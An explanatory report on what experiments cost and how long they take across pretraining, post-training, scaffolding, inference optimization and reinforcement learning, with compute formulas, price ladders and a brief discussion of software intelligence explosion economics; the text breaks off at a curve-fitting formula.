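# The cost and speed of experiments in different kinds of AI software research

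## What it takes to test an idea in AI research

Broadly, AI systems improve because developers use more computing power and researchers find better software. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) count almost everything except the hardware as software, including a model's design, its training procedure, its data and the programs around it. Researchers can rarely prove in advance that a software idea will work. A researcher who suspects that cleaner training text will help has to test it, which takes chips, working hours and calendar time. A new wording for a prompt may take minutes to test, while a new way of training a large model may take weeks on thousands of chips.

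Most of this research now concerns large language models, which are mathematical functions with billions of numbers called parameters. Training adjusts them so that the model gets better at predicting the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. The work runs on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many simple calculations at once.

### Four areas of research

Pretraining is the first and usually the largest training stage, in which a model learns to predict text and other data. A typical idea to test is whether the model learns more from the same number of tokens when researchers remove low-quality pages from the training text. The newsletter of Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, gives data filtering as an example of a software improvement, along with rotary embeddings, which encode each token's position in the text. A clean test of either requires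 training two models from scratch, one with the change and one without.

Post-training follows pretraining and shapes a model's behaviour and skills. It includes fine-tuning, which continues training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks (each complete attempt is a rollout) and training reinforces the attempts that score well. A typical idea is to teach a model to use tools. Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion parameters, learned through fine-tuning to call a calculator, a search engine and three other tools. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) puts the compute for that fine-tuning at about 0.1% of the model's pretraining compute, and reports shares below 1% for most of the techniques it surveys. Those figures are from 2023, and by 2025 Eth and Davidson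 saw signs that fine-tuning was becoming longer and more central to what models can do.

Scaffolding is the prompts, tools and control code added around a trained model to change what it can do without retraining it. In the "tree of thoughts" method, a program has the model propose several next steps on a problem, rate them, and continue from the promising ones. Testing the method requires no training, only running the same model on the same problems with and without the program. But Davidson and colleagues estimate that each answer costs about 100 times as much to produce with this method.

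Inference optimization makes a trained model cheaper or faster to run without changing what it can do. Quantization, a common example, stores the parameters at lower numerical precision, so they take up less memory and move through the chip faster. The researcher measures speed before and after, then checks that the answers have not become worse.

### Experiment cost and its units

Experiment cost is the compute, labour and money needed to learn whether an idea works. Researchers count compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of them one addition or multiplication. For training, most use a rule that goes back to *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020):

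training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 comes from adding up the operations in two passes through the model, as *ScAn-Bench* (2026) also explains. As a token passes forward, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition, for 2 operations. A backward pass then works out how each parameter should change, which takes about twice as many operations and adds 4. People often write the rule as 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (the "data").

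*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) pairs a model of 1 billion parameters with 20 billion tokens. The rule of 6 FLOP per parameter per token puts its training compute at 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP. *UberWeb* (2026) applies the same rule to Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters and 36 trillion training tokens, and gets 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about 14,000 times as much.

The rule needs adjusting in some cases. Mixture-of-experts models use only a fraction of their parameters on each token, so N counts only the active ones, which for the model Trinity Large are 13 billion out of 400 billion. The rule also leaves out the computation that relates tokens to one another, which becomes significant when texts are very long. For reinforcement learning, *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) adds two forward passes to the usual training computation, one to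 generate the rollouts and one through a fixed reference model, which raises the total from 6 to about 10 operations per parameter per token.

Laboratories pay for chips by the hour, so the GPU-hour, one chip used for one hour, is a more practical unit than FLOP. Converting FLOP into GPU-hours requires the utilization, the share of a chip's peak calculating rate that a job achieves. At 40% utilization on a chip with a peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, a round number for recent data-centre hardware, the small model above needs about 83 GPU-hours and Qwen3-8B about 1.2 million. At 10% utilization, the same training runs need four times as many GPU-hours.

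Published utilization figures need some care because "utilization" also has a looser meaning. Sheinberg, Gupta and Li (2026) point out in *Plenty of Room in the Middle* that Nvidia's standard monitoring tool reports only whether the chip is doing anything at a given moment, so a job that occupies one of the 108 processors on an A100 chip can show up as 100% utilization. According to *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* (2024), two clusters at Shanghai AI Laboratory had median GPU utilization of 97% and 99% by the loose measure, while the median share of active processors was around 40%. Even an active processor may be running below its peak.

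A test also needs an outcome to measure, and in pretraining that is usually the training loss. The loss is the average, over all tokens, of the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct next token. If the model gave the correct token a probability of one quarter, the loss on that token is 1.39. A perfect prediction has a loss of 0. Loss is convenient because every run produces it during training, but it is only a proxy for the outcome that matters, so developers also run finished or partly trained models through sets of test questions.

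### Where the time goes

Feedback latency is the calendar time between having an idea and getting a trustworthy result. It has five parts: writing the code, waiting for chips, running the experiment, evaluating the outcome, and repeating the process enough times to be confident. Buying more chips shortens some of these much more than others.

Having more chips does little to help with writing code unless they run an AI system that writes it, which is already happening. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a July 2025 workshop where a machine learning researcher said that, on well-chosen tasks, AI models did in 30 minutes what would have taken him hours.

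Waiting for chips is harder to predict. A larger cluster shortens the queue, but an experiment that needs more chips at once tends to wait longer. On the university cluster of 319 GPUs that Sheinberg and colleagues monitored, the median wait was nearly 2 hours for a job on one GPU and 2 days for a job on several, even though overall compute utilization was only 29%. Each job reserved whole GPUs whether it needed them or not, and about 80% of users' requested running times were far off the actual ones, so the scheduling software had bad information to plan with. The data cover ten days in autumn 2024, and chemists and chemical engineers accounted for most of the reserved time, so an AI company's queue may look different. A scheduler can also trade one delay for another. *Analysis of Large-Scale Multi-Tenant GPU Clusters for DNN Training Workloads* (2019) describes a Microsoft cluster where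 large jobs started sooner when the scheduler spread them over many servers, but this made the paths between their chips longer.

Part of a training experiment's running time is hard to reduce, because training steps have to happen one after another. In each step, the model processes a batch of tokens and its parameters change, and the next step starts from the changed parameters. The total number of tokens equals the tokens per step times the number of steps, as *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?* (2026) sets out. Extra chips can share the work within a step, or they can process a bigger batch so that training needs fewer steps. Past some batch size, however, additional tokens improve each step less and less. The chips also have to exchange results at every step, which Konishi, Tsubouchi and Tsuruta (2026), in *SAKURAONE*, describe as a fundamental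 limit on training across many GPUs. The Shanghai engineers made a 123-billion-parameter model train about 16% faster on 2,048 GPUs just by dividing it among the chips differently. Big runs also fail more often. In the Shanghai logs, infrastructure faults caused 11% of the job failures but accounted for over 82% of the GPU time of failed jobs.

Evaluation includes periods when GPUs sit idle, and adding more GPUs does not shorten them. *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* describes one evaluation of a 7-billion-parameter model on HumanEval, a set of programming problems. Loading the model and preparing the data took 29.5% of the time. Running the programs the model had written to check whether they worked took another 19.0%, during which the GPU was idle. For some other tests, this last stage took up to 30 minutes. Separating the stages and scheduling them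 better cut evaluation time by a factor of up to 1.8 without new hardware.

Extra chips help most when researchers need to repeat a run. Training starts from random parameter values and takes the data in random order, so two runs of the same recipe give slightly different results, and a small improvement may be luck. Repeat runs don't depend on each other, so with enough chips, five take about as long as one, though they cost five times as much. Researchers can't run experiments in parallel this way when each result suggests the next experiment.

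Suppose, with invented numbers, that writing the code takes 8 hours, the queue 4, training 40, evaluation 2, and two repeat runs another 80, for a total of 134 hours. With three times as many chips, the repeats can run alongside the first attempt, and the total drops to 54 hours. With thirty times as many chips and a perfect tenfold speed-up of each run, training takes 4 hours and the total is 18, but the new hardware has not shortened the other 14. This is an example of Amdahl's law, which describes how the parts of a process that nobody has sped up come to take up most of the total time. The same law limits the gain from faster programming. With the original chips, an AI system that wrote the code instantly would reduce the total from 134 hours to 126.

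### Cheap, quick and predictive tests

The cost and speed of an experiment are separate, though people often treat them as one property. A thousand GPUs running for one hour use about as many GPU-hours as one GPU running for six weeks. Neither cost nor speed determines how well a test predicts the outcome that matters, which is normally the performance of a large model in actual use.

The Shanghai clusters show that a test can need little computing and still be slow. In 2023 records from one of them, evaluation jobs made up 92.9% of all jobs but used 0.8% of the GPU time, and they typically needed fewer than four GPUs. Pretraining made up 3.2% of jobs and used 94.0% of the time. Yet evaluation jobs waited longest in the queue, because the laboratory had reserved most of its chips for pretraining and researchers submitted evaluations in large batches at low priority, to run on whatever was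 left over. The delay came from how the laboratory set its priorities and had almost nothing to do with the size of the tests, so a laboratory could reverse the order by changing those priorities.

A cheap, quick test can still fail to predict whether an idea will work elsewhere. The Epoch AI newsletter quotes Alex Paino, who helped pretrain OpenAI's GPT-4.5, on the many innovations that "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale." A small test can also make a good idea look bad. Reinforcement learning for reasoning would plausibly have been a waste of time on a model as small as GPT-2, from 2019, so a researcher with only small models might have discarded one of the most useful ideas in the field. A result transfers when it holds up at a larger scale or on a different test.

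### Measuring gains and the returns to research

A lower loss from better data and a higher exam score from a new scaffold are hard to compare. Davidson and colleagues convert both into a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. They measure the performance of a model trained with compute C, with and without the improvement, and estimate how much training compute, C′, a model without the improvement would need to reach the better score. The gain is C′ divided by C. For example, GPT-3 was trained with about 20 times as much compute as Toolformer, but Toolformer beat it on tests of factual knowledge and mathematics, so Toolformer's gain on those tests exceeds 20.

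A gain of 20 on arithmetic is worth much less than a model trained with 20 times the compute, which would be better at nearly everything. Davidson and colleagues also worked from other people's published results and have limited confidence in any single estimate. The gain may also change with the amount of training compute, in which case a figure from a small model would be a poor guide to the gain in a large one.

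The unit matters for a larger argument about automated researchers, meaning AI agents that propose, run and interpret AI experiments with little human help. Toner and colleagues note that OpenAI aims to build one by March 2028. If such agents improve AI software, the same chips can run more or better agents, which improve the software further. But good ideas tend to get harder to find, which works against this process.

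Eth and Davidson measure the balance by the returns to research, r, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once. In their toy example, one AI researcher writes one paper a month and 2 papers double efficiency, so after two months the same hardware runs two such researchers. If the next doubling takes 3 papers, it arrives in a month and a half and progress is speeding up; if it takes 6, it arrives in three months and progress is slowing down. Each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. At r = 0.7 that is 35% longer each time, at r = 1 the pace is constant, and above 1 the doublings come faster each time. This last case, in which AI improves AI software at an accelerating pace without additional hardware, is a software intelligence explosion.

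The computing power that experiments need affects which case is realistic, because automated researchers would multiply the supply of ideas and code while the supply of chips stayed fixed. Eth and Davidson first put r at roughly 1 to 4, using data from years in which computing power was growing. Holding hardware constant, they lower the range to about 0.5 to 2, which still includes the threshold of 1. The low end applies if progress requires large experiments, and the high end if prompting and scaffolding can produce much of it. The Epoch AI newsletter gives a reason to lean towards the low end: much of the past gain in software efficiency may have come from training a few good designs at ever larger scale. It adds that better data might escape this limit. The debate therefore depends partly on whether the areas where tests are quick and need little computing power contain enough improvements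 that also work in large models.

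## What published records show about the price of experiments

AI companies rarely publish what a single experiment costs, but they sometimes disclose a year's spending on computing power. Outside analysts can estimate how much of that spending went into training the models a company released. The rest is an upper limit on what the company spent on experiments.

### Final training runs and the rest of the budget

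Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, made this comparison for three companies. Two of them, the Chinese AI developers MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed their compute spending on research and development (R&D) when they listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. MiniMax spent $141 million in the year to September 2025, and Z.ai spent $216 million in the year to June 2025. A company pays for a model's development some months before releasing it, so Denain and Wu matched each total with the models released in a period starting one quarter later.

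For most of those models they took the training compute from Epoch AI's database and converted it into dollars:

cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second × utilization × 3,600) × price per GPU-hour

The part in brackets is the number of operations that one chip completes in an hour. They used a peak of 989 trillion FLOP per second, a utilization of 15–35% for pretraining and fine-tuning, and a price of $1.50 to $3.00 per GPU-hour. They then drew 50,000 random combinations to see how much the result varied. For reinforcement learning, they assumed lower utilization (5–20% in the main text, 1–10% in the appendix).

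OpenAI had made no such filing. Epoch AI based its estimate for 2024 on documents that OpenAI showed investors that September, so the figures for the last quarter are projections. Press reports on the documents gave $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research compute, with the research cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI took that to mean two years, which makes the research bill $2 billion and the total $5 billion. For GPT-4.5, it assumed 40,000 to 100,000 chips running for 90 to 165 days. At $1.50 to $3.00 per chip per hour, the model could have cost anywhere from $130 million to $1.2 billion.

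Final training runs accounted for 9.6% of R&D compute spending at OpenAI, 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai. The rest went to experiments at various scales, synthetic training data, basic research and unreleased models.

MiniMax's higher share depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose final run may have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, the share drops to 12.2%. That is probably too low, because the total still includes what MiniMax spent on Hailuo research. Denain and Wu also considered whether companies behind the frontier need fewer experiments because they can copy what works. MiniMax fits that idea but Z.ai doesn't, and three companies are too few to settle the question.

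For the two Chinese companies, the estimated share of spending that went to final runs is inversely proportional to the assumed utilization. If those runs had reached 40% utilization, the shares would be little more than half as large. MiniMax's final runs would have to have cost more than twice the estimate to make up half of its spending. The broad finding therefore looks fairly safe, though the estimated shares aren't accurate to a decimal place.

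The figures don't show how the rest of the money was divided among research areas. It may have paid for pretraining experiments, synthetic data or scaffold tests. The figures also measure dollars rather than operations, and experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs because jobs fail and researchers stop to debug. If OpenAI's other R&D work ran at half the utilization of its final runs, the final runs would account for 9.6% of the spending but 17.5% of the FLOP.

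The balance between the main training run and other work was very different in a smaller project, the training of SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion parameters, by Hugging Face, a company that hosts and develops open models. *The Smol Training Playbook* reports that the main run took 276,480 GPU-hours, while experiments, debugging and a restart took 161,280, so the main run was 63% of the total. The team already had a working recipe from an earlier model, and the count covers only pretraining and the stage just after it. The main run's share would presumably be much lower at a laboratory that was looking for new methods or that counted all its research.

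### A price ladder for pretraining

The same formula can estimate the price of a single experiment. Nvidia's H100 chip also has a peak of 989 trillion FLOP per second, so at an assumed 40% utilization it delivers 1.42 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per hour. Training the earlier example model, with 1 billion parameters and 20 billion tokens, would take about 84 GPU-hours, or $210 at an assumed $2.50 per GPU-hour. Eight chips would finish it in under 11 hours.

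In a more demanding test, the SmolLM3 team tried changes on the full 3-billion-parameter model but trained it on 100 billion tokens instead of the final 11 trillion. By the formula, one such run costs about $3,200.

The most expensive experiments are near-frontier ones, often assumed to use 1% of the compute of a frontier training run. The largest known run on Epoch AI's list is xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. One percent of that takes about 3.5 million GPU-hours, or two weeks on 10,000 chips, and costs about $9 million. For comparison, *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) gives 2.788 million GPU-hours for the entire final run of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with 671 billion parameters. If newer models have used more compute than Grok 4, the price of a near-frontier experiment has risen in proportion.

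| Experiment | Training compute (FLOP) | At 40% utilization | At 20% utilization |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters, 20 billion tokens | 1.2 × 10²⁰ | 84 GPU-hours, $210 | 169 GPU-hours, $420 |
| 3 billion parameters, 100 billion tokens | 1.8 × 10²¹ | 1,260 GPU-hours, $3,200 | 2,530 GPU-hours, $6,300 |
| 1% of a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 5 × 10²⁴ | 3.5 million GPU-hours, $9 million | 7 million GPU-hours, $18 million |

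Halving the utilization doubles the calendar time as well, so the near-frontier experiment takes four weeks on 10,000 chips instead of two.

The 20% column may be closer to the utilization a small team gets. Hugging Face's standard experiment trains a 1-billion-parameter model on 45 billion tokens, which takes about a day and a half on eight H100s, or roughly 300 GPU-hours. The formula gives 190 GPU-hours at 40% utilization, which implies that the experiment's utilization is about 25%. The same calculation for the main SmolLM3 run gives about 20%, including downtime, if its chips were also H100s. Across Denain and Wu's ranges for utilization and price, the near-frontier experiment would cost between $6 million and $28 million.

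An actual cost is also available for comparison at the smallest scale. *Training a 2.7B MoE from scratch for $200*, a post on Hugging Face's community blog, describes volunteers who took turns training one small mixture-of-experts model on about 5.2 billion tokens. The $200 covered about 90 H100-hours, including some fine-tuning for chat, or about $2.22 per H100-hour.

These prices are for one run, and a clean comparison needs two runs unless a suitable baseline already exists. The largest companies can still run many experiments of this size. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* estimates that OpenAI had computing power equal to 1.7 million H100s in 2025 and used roughly half of it for R&D. That half could run about 85 experiments at once, each on 10,000 chips, if OpenAI used it for nothing else.

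### The bill for testing a scaffold

The price of a scaffolding test comes from a different formula:

cost = tasks × attempts per task × tokens per attempt × price per token

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) gives an unusually complete record of costs. It covers AI agents built on nine models and tested on nine benchmarks, or sets of tasks, in areas such as coding and web navigation. The agents made 21,730 attempts at tasks, which used about 2.5 billion tokens and cost about $40,000. The average attempt therefore used about 115,000 tokens and cost about $1.84. At that rate, one attempt at each of 50 tasks would cost about $92.

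The average hides large differences. Running one agent through the cheapest benchmark cost $13 on average, and through the most expensive, Online Mind2Web, over $450. Kapoor and colleagues left Claude Opus 4.1 out of Online Mind2Web because they expected it to cost about $20,000. On the same benchmark, GPT-5 in a scaffold called SeeAct cost $171 and Claude Sonnet 4 in one called Browser-Use cost $1,577, with accuracy only two percentage points apart. (The models differ too, so the scaffolds don't explain the whole gap.)

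A single pass through a benchmark is often too small to distinguish two similar scaffolds. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) reports a median leaderboard cost of $163 for 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, where agents fix real faults in software projects. If two scaffolds each solve about half of 50 tasks, the difference between their scores has a standard error of 10 percentage points. Reducing that to 2 points takes 1,250 independent rollouts per scaffold, which would cost about $4,100 per scaffold at the median price of $3.26 per task.

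Choosing tasks well reduces the cost of comparing agents. Ndzomga kept only tasks that between 30% and 70% of earlier agents had solved, since a task that nearly every agent passes or fails does little to distinguish better agents from worse ones. This cut the number of tasks by 44–70% and mostly preserved the ranking of agents, although predictions of their scores became much less reliable. Even in a hard case, when the agents used scaffolds that had played no part in choosing the tasks, the best selection methods ordered about 90% of pairs of agents correctly. The misordered pairs probably include many agents with similar performance, and a researcher testing a small change to a scaffold is usually comparing such a pair.

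Searching for a good scaffold means paying for many such tests. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which a coding agent repeatedly rewrites its own scaffold while the underlying model stays the same. One run on SWE-bench produced 80 new agents, took about two weeks and cost about $22,000. The best agent solved 50% of the test tasks, up from 20% for the original.

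Evaluating an agent on 60 tasks cost about $350, so Zhang and colleagues tested in stages. Each new agent first attempted 10 tasks, to check that it could still edit code. Those that passed attempted 50 more, and an agent went on to another 140 only if it had solved over 40% and ranked among the top two so far. Each round still took more than 8 hours on average, with two agents in progress at a time. The project's $22,000 would pay for about 100 runs of the $210 small pretraining experiment, so a scaffolding project isn't necessarily cheaper than a pretraining one.

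Easier tasks and a cheaper model lower the price a great deal. Zhang and colleagues paid $5 to run o3-mini on 60 tasks from Polyglot, a set of shorter programming exercises. Prices for strong models on SWE-bench hardly changed over the following months. *Group-Evolving Agents* (2026) reports $370 for 60 tasks with Claude Sonnet 4.5, or $120 with the smaller Haiku 4.5, and about $13,000 for a complete search. Cost still limits the length of these searches. One experiment in *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026) stopped at 1,024 evaluations to limit spending, whereas earlier work had used 8,000 for a single task.

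Running tasks in parallel shortens an evaluation. Kapoor and colleagues used hundreds of virtual machines to finish in hours evaluations that would have taken weeks one task at a time. But the steps within a rollout must run in sequence, because the agent needs the result of each action before it can choose the next, so the complete test takes at least as long as its slowest task. If a scaffold is meant to keep an agent working for a day, each test takes a day, and testing ten successive revisions takes at least ten days.

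Long tasks also use more tokens. An agent that writes 50 tokens a second continuously produces 4.3 million in a day, which would cost $43 at the September 2025 price of GPT-5 and $324 at that of Claude Opus 4.1. Three attempts at each of 50 such tasks would cost between $6,500 and $49,000, excluding the tokens the agent reads. Researchers can discover within minutes on a shorter task that a tool crashes, but they need long tasks to test whether the notes an agent made in its first hour are still useful in its twentieth.

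### The stages of testing an inference optimization

Inference optimization probably has the quickest first test of any research area. A typical target is a kernel, a small program that performs one operation on the chip, such as multiplying two tables of numbers. If the operation takes a millisecond, a researcher can time a thousand repetitions in a second, for less than a tenth of a cent at $2.50 per GPU-hour. Preparing the program to run often takes longer than timing it. Because kernels can be timed so quickly, they are well suited to automated search by systems such as Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve.

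To check that a faster kernel is still correct, the researcher compares its output with that of a slower, trusted kernel on inputs of many sizes. The outputs rarely match exactly, because adding numbers in a different order changes the rounding, so the researcher has to decide how much error is acceptable. The researcher then tests whether the whole model still answers as well as before. MMLU, a common test of academic knowledge, has about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. At 500 tokens per question and 2 FLOP per parameter per token, a model with 8 billion parameters needs about 1.1 × 10¹⁷ FLOP to read them all. At 40% utilization, that takes one chip five minutes and costs 20 cents. Such a test won't show errors that build up over long answers. Checking for those requires generating long answers, which takes far more time.

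Under Amdahl's law, doubling the speed of a kernel that accounts for 20% of a model's running time cuts the total by only 10%. Measuring the real effect requires the complete serving system and a realistic mix of short and long requests. Three hours of this testing on eight chips would cost $60, and testing a model that needs more chips would cost more. The measurement conditions also have to resemble normal use. Kapoor and colleagues warn that their timing data may be unrepresentative, because running so many evaluations at once can trigger providers' rate limits.

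Tests on a small model can miss an idea's benefit altogether. Josephson gives the example of multi-query attention, a design change that reduces the memory a model needs while generating text. When it appeared in 2019, researchers tested it mainly on small models, where memory was not a major constraint, so its value became clear only as models grew.

In the last stage, the company sends a small share of live user requests to the new version and watches for errors and delays. Demand changes over the day and the week, so a thorough trial could last a week. The trial needs little extra compute, since the chips would be serving users anyway, but any mistake now affects customers. Feedback on a kernel can therefore take a week, even though timing it takes a second. Most ideas that fail, however, do so in the early checks, which cost almost nothing.

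### Post-training costs since 2023

In 2023, post-training looked like a cheap way to improve a model. Most of the techniques that Davidson and colleagues surveyed raised benchmark performance more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training, and in the lowest cases less than 0.01%. They cite an estimate of about $50 million for the compute that trained GPT-4, so these shares would be less than $500,000 and less than $5,000. Chain-of-thought prompting, where the model writes out its reasoning, needed no training but made each answer about 10 times as expensive.

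These were the costs of applying a technique that already worked. They exclude researchers' labour, which Davidson and colleagues say they did not estimate, and the compute for earlier failed attempts. Experimenting therefore cost more than these percentages, even in 2023.

Small fine-tuning runs are still cheap. Fine-tuning a model with 8 billion parameters on 100 million tokens takes 4.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, which costs about $8 at the ladder's prices. But developers now want models that can act as agents, and evaluating an agent can cost more than training it. In Ndzomga's data, prices for the 50 SWE-bench tasks range from 8 cents to $32 per task, so one evaluation could cost from $4 to $1,600.

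Preparing the training material has become expensive too. A coding agent learns from software tasks that each come with a working copy of the program and tests to check the result. *daVinci-Env* (2026) reports that building about 45,000 of these tasks cost $891,000. Generating attempted solutions with another model and selecting the useful ones added $576,000, bringing the total to about $1.47 million. Later experiments can reuse the collection, so this is a setup cost rather than the price of one experiment, but a newcomer has to pay it or rely on what others have released.

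The training itself has also grown in some cases. For OpenAI's first reasoning models, Epoch AI assumed that the additional training took between 1% and 30% of the base model's compute. Much of that was reinforcement learning, whose cost has to be calculated separately because it includes rollouts as well as training. The costs and running times of typical tests in the other areas are listed below. These figures exclude time spent writing code and waiting for chips. Where a training cost is a range, the lower figure assumes 40% utilization and the higher one 20%.

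| Area | Test | Cost | Running time | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 1 billion parameters, 20 billion tokens | $210–420 | 11–21 hours on 8 chips | Price ladder |
| Pretraining | 1% of the largest known run | $9–18 million | 2–4 weeks on 10,000 chips | Price ladder |
| Fine-tuning | 8 billion parameters, 100 million tokens | $8–17, plus data and evaluation | 25–50 minutes on 8 chips, plus evaluation | Price ladder |
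| Scaffolding | One agent on 50 SWE-bench tasks | Median $163, maximum $1,600 | As long as the slowest task, if all run in parallel | Ndzomga |
| Scaffolding | Search over 80 agents | About $22,000 | About 2 weeks | Zhang and colleagues |
| Inference optimization | Timing a kernel | Under 1 cent | Seconds | Worked example |
| Inference optimization | 14,000 multiple-choice questions, 8 billion parameters | About 20 cents | 5 minutes on 1 chip | Worked example |
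| Inference optimization | Speed of the whole system | About $60 | 3 hours on 8 chips | Worked example |
| Inference optimization | Live traffic | Little extra compute | Up to a week | Worked example |

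## What a reinforcement-learning experiment costs and how long it takes

In reinforcement learning, chips spend most of their time producing rollouts rather than updating the model's parameters, so the price formula for pretraining doesn't directly apply. Training also has to wait for rollouts to finish, which sets a minimum running time however many chips are used.

### One training step

A reasoning model writes out a long chain of working before it answers. Developers train such models by repeating a short cycle thousands of times on problems with checkable answers. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues used a typical version of this cycle to train an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025).

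Each step starts with 48 problems. The model attempts every problem 16 times, writing up to about 14,000 tokens per attempt, so a step produces 768 attempts, or rollouts. A checking program then gives each rollout a reward of 1 if the final answer is right and −1 if it is wrong. The update makes the model more likely to produce rollouts with rewards above the average for their problem, and less likely to produce those below it. If 4 of the 16 rollouts are correct, the average reward is −0.5, so the correct rollouts are 1.5 above it and the wrong ones 0.5 below. If all 16 are correct, or all wrong, every reward equals the average and the problem contributes nothing to the update. The new parameters then go to the chips that generate rollouts for the next step.

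Training an agent follows the same cycle, as *ROSE* (2026) sets out, except that each rollout consists of several actions and their results.

Generating the rollouts takes most of the time. *Laminar* (Sheng, Tong et al., 2025) reports that it takes up to 83.1% of the total for reasoning tasks, and *DORA* (Hu, Liu et al., 2026) gives a range of 50–80%. In an experiment on software tasks in *PEARL* (2026), generation took 81.8% of the time even though it had four times as many GPUs as training.

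Generation is slow because a model produces tokens one after another, and for each token the chip has to read all the parameters from memory. An 8-billion-parameter model at two bytes per parameter takes up 16 gigabytes. An H100 can read about 3.35 trillion bytes per second, or the whole model roughly 210 times a second. A single rollout therefore produces about 210 tokens a second and uses about 0.3% of the chip's peak calculating rate. With 64 rollouts in progress, the chip can produce a token for each of them every time it reads the parameters, and utilization could reach about 20%. But on some tasks, according to Sheng and colleagues, the longest 1% of rollouts are at least ten times the median length, so towards the end of a step each chip may be working on only a few rollouts. The update uses the chips better because the model can process all the tokens of a finished rollout at once.

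This is why Denain and Wu assumed lower utilization for reinforcement learning. They don't explain why their article uses 5–20% in the main text and 1–10% in the appendix, and neither range comes from measurements. The midpoints on a logarithmic scale are 10% and about 3%, so the same number of operations would cost about three times as much under the appendix's assumption. Compared with pretraining at 40% utilization, each operation would cost 4 times as much at 10% and about 13 times as much at 3%.

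### The minimum running time

In synchronous training, every rollout in a step has to finish before the update, and the next rollouts can't start until the update is complete. A run therefore takes at least:

number of steps × time for the slowest rollout in a step

A run of 1,000 steps takes about 7 days if the slowest rollout in each step takes 10 minutes, and about 83 days if it takes 2 hours. Extra chips can generate more rollouts in parallel, but a rollout can't start until the parameters it needs exist.

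Ten minutes is realistic for mathematics. In one test by Sheng and colleagues with a 32-billion-parameter model, the average rollout took just under 5 minutes and the slowest nearly 14. At 14 minutes per step, 1,000 synchronous steps would take almost 10 days. The two-hour figure is hypothetical, but it would apply to an agent that works on one task for that long.

Measurements from real clusters show that extra hardware helps little. When Hu and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter model synchronously on 64 GPUs, generation that could not overlap with training took 14.9 minutes per step, or 65% of the total. On 128 GPUs, the share rose to 73%. Their throughput figures imply that doubling the number of chips made synchronous training only about 14% faster. Dividing the model among more chips produces each token sooner, but Sheng and colleagues found the benefit marginal.

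Developers can shorten the run by cutting off long attempts or by taking fewer, larger steps, but either choice changes what the model learns. The wait for attempts to finish can also grow as training proceeds, because the attempts can get longer. *Libra* (2026) reports that the average length of an attempt on one set of agent tasks rose from about 2,500 tokens to about 11,500 during training.

### Asynchronous training

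Asynchronous training lets generation continue while the parameters change. Usually, one group of chips produces rollouts while another trains on whichever ones are ready, so a slow rollout no longer holds up the rest. But some rollouts come from an older version of the model, which may make different mistakes from the current one. Engineers call this staleness and measure it in parameter updates.

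Most systems limit how stale a rollout can be, so a run still has a minimum length, though a shorter one. If a rollout takes two hours and can be at most three updates old, the model can be updated only about three times every two hours, and the 83-day run would take at least 28 days. A higher limit would shorten the run further, but the training data would be less relevant to the current model.

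Published speed-ups depend on what the developers measured. Sheng and colleagues' asynchronous system processed 2.56 times as many tokens per second as a synchronous one on average, and about 5.5 times as many in the best case. But the model improved only 1.59 to 1.77 times as fast, which matters more to a researcher waiting for a result. In the same tests, the synchronous system improved the model faster than the other asynchronous systems did, because staleness and related problems outweighed their higher throughput.

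Hu and colleagues report up to 2.12 times the throughput on 128 GPUs, and an overall speed-up of two to four times in production at their employer, the Chinese company Meituan. In a 100-step test, the model learned about as well as with synchronous training, though somewhat more slowly with a staleness limit of three than with a limit of one. *Agent Lightning v1.0* (2026) describes a variant in which generation and training take turns on the same chips without waiting for the slowest rollout, and reports that it is about twice as fast with fewer GPUs. All these figures come from the systems' own developers. It seems safer to expect learning to speed up by 1.5 to 2 times than to rely on the larger throughput numbers.

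Developers disagree about what to do with a rollout that is still running when the parameters change. Discarding it saves time but removes the longest chains of reasoning from the training data. Continuing it with the new parameters keeps the text already generated, but one answer then comes from several versions of the model, which Sheng and colleagues and Hu and colleagues consider harmful. Khatri and colleagues nevertheless chose PipelineRL, which continues rollouts this way, because the model learned more efficiently with it than with a method that alternated between generating and training in batches.

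It is also unclear how far the field has switched to asynchronous training. *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes most large-scale implementations as still synchronous, while *Libra* describes recent systems as commonly asynchronous. The main reason to stay synchronous, given in *WAR* (2026), is that every rollout then comes from the latest version of the model.

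### Predicting a long run from its early results

A researcher comparing two training methods wants to know which will be better after a long run, preferably without paying for two long runs. Khatri and colleagues, most of whom did the work at Meta, used more than 400,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia's GB200 chips to study whether early results are enough. They kept 1,000 problems out of training, measured the share of attempts on them that were correct (the pass rate), and fitted this curve:

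R = R₀ + (A − R₀) ÷ (1 + (C_mid ÷ C)^B)

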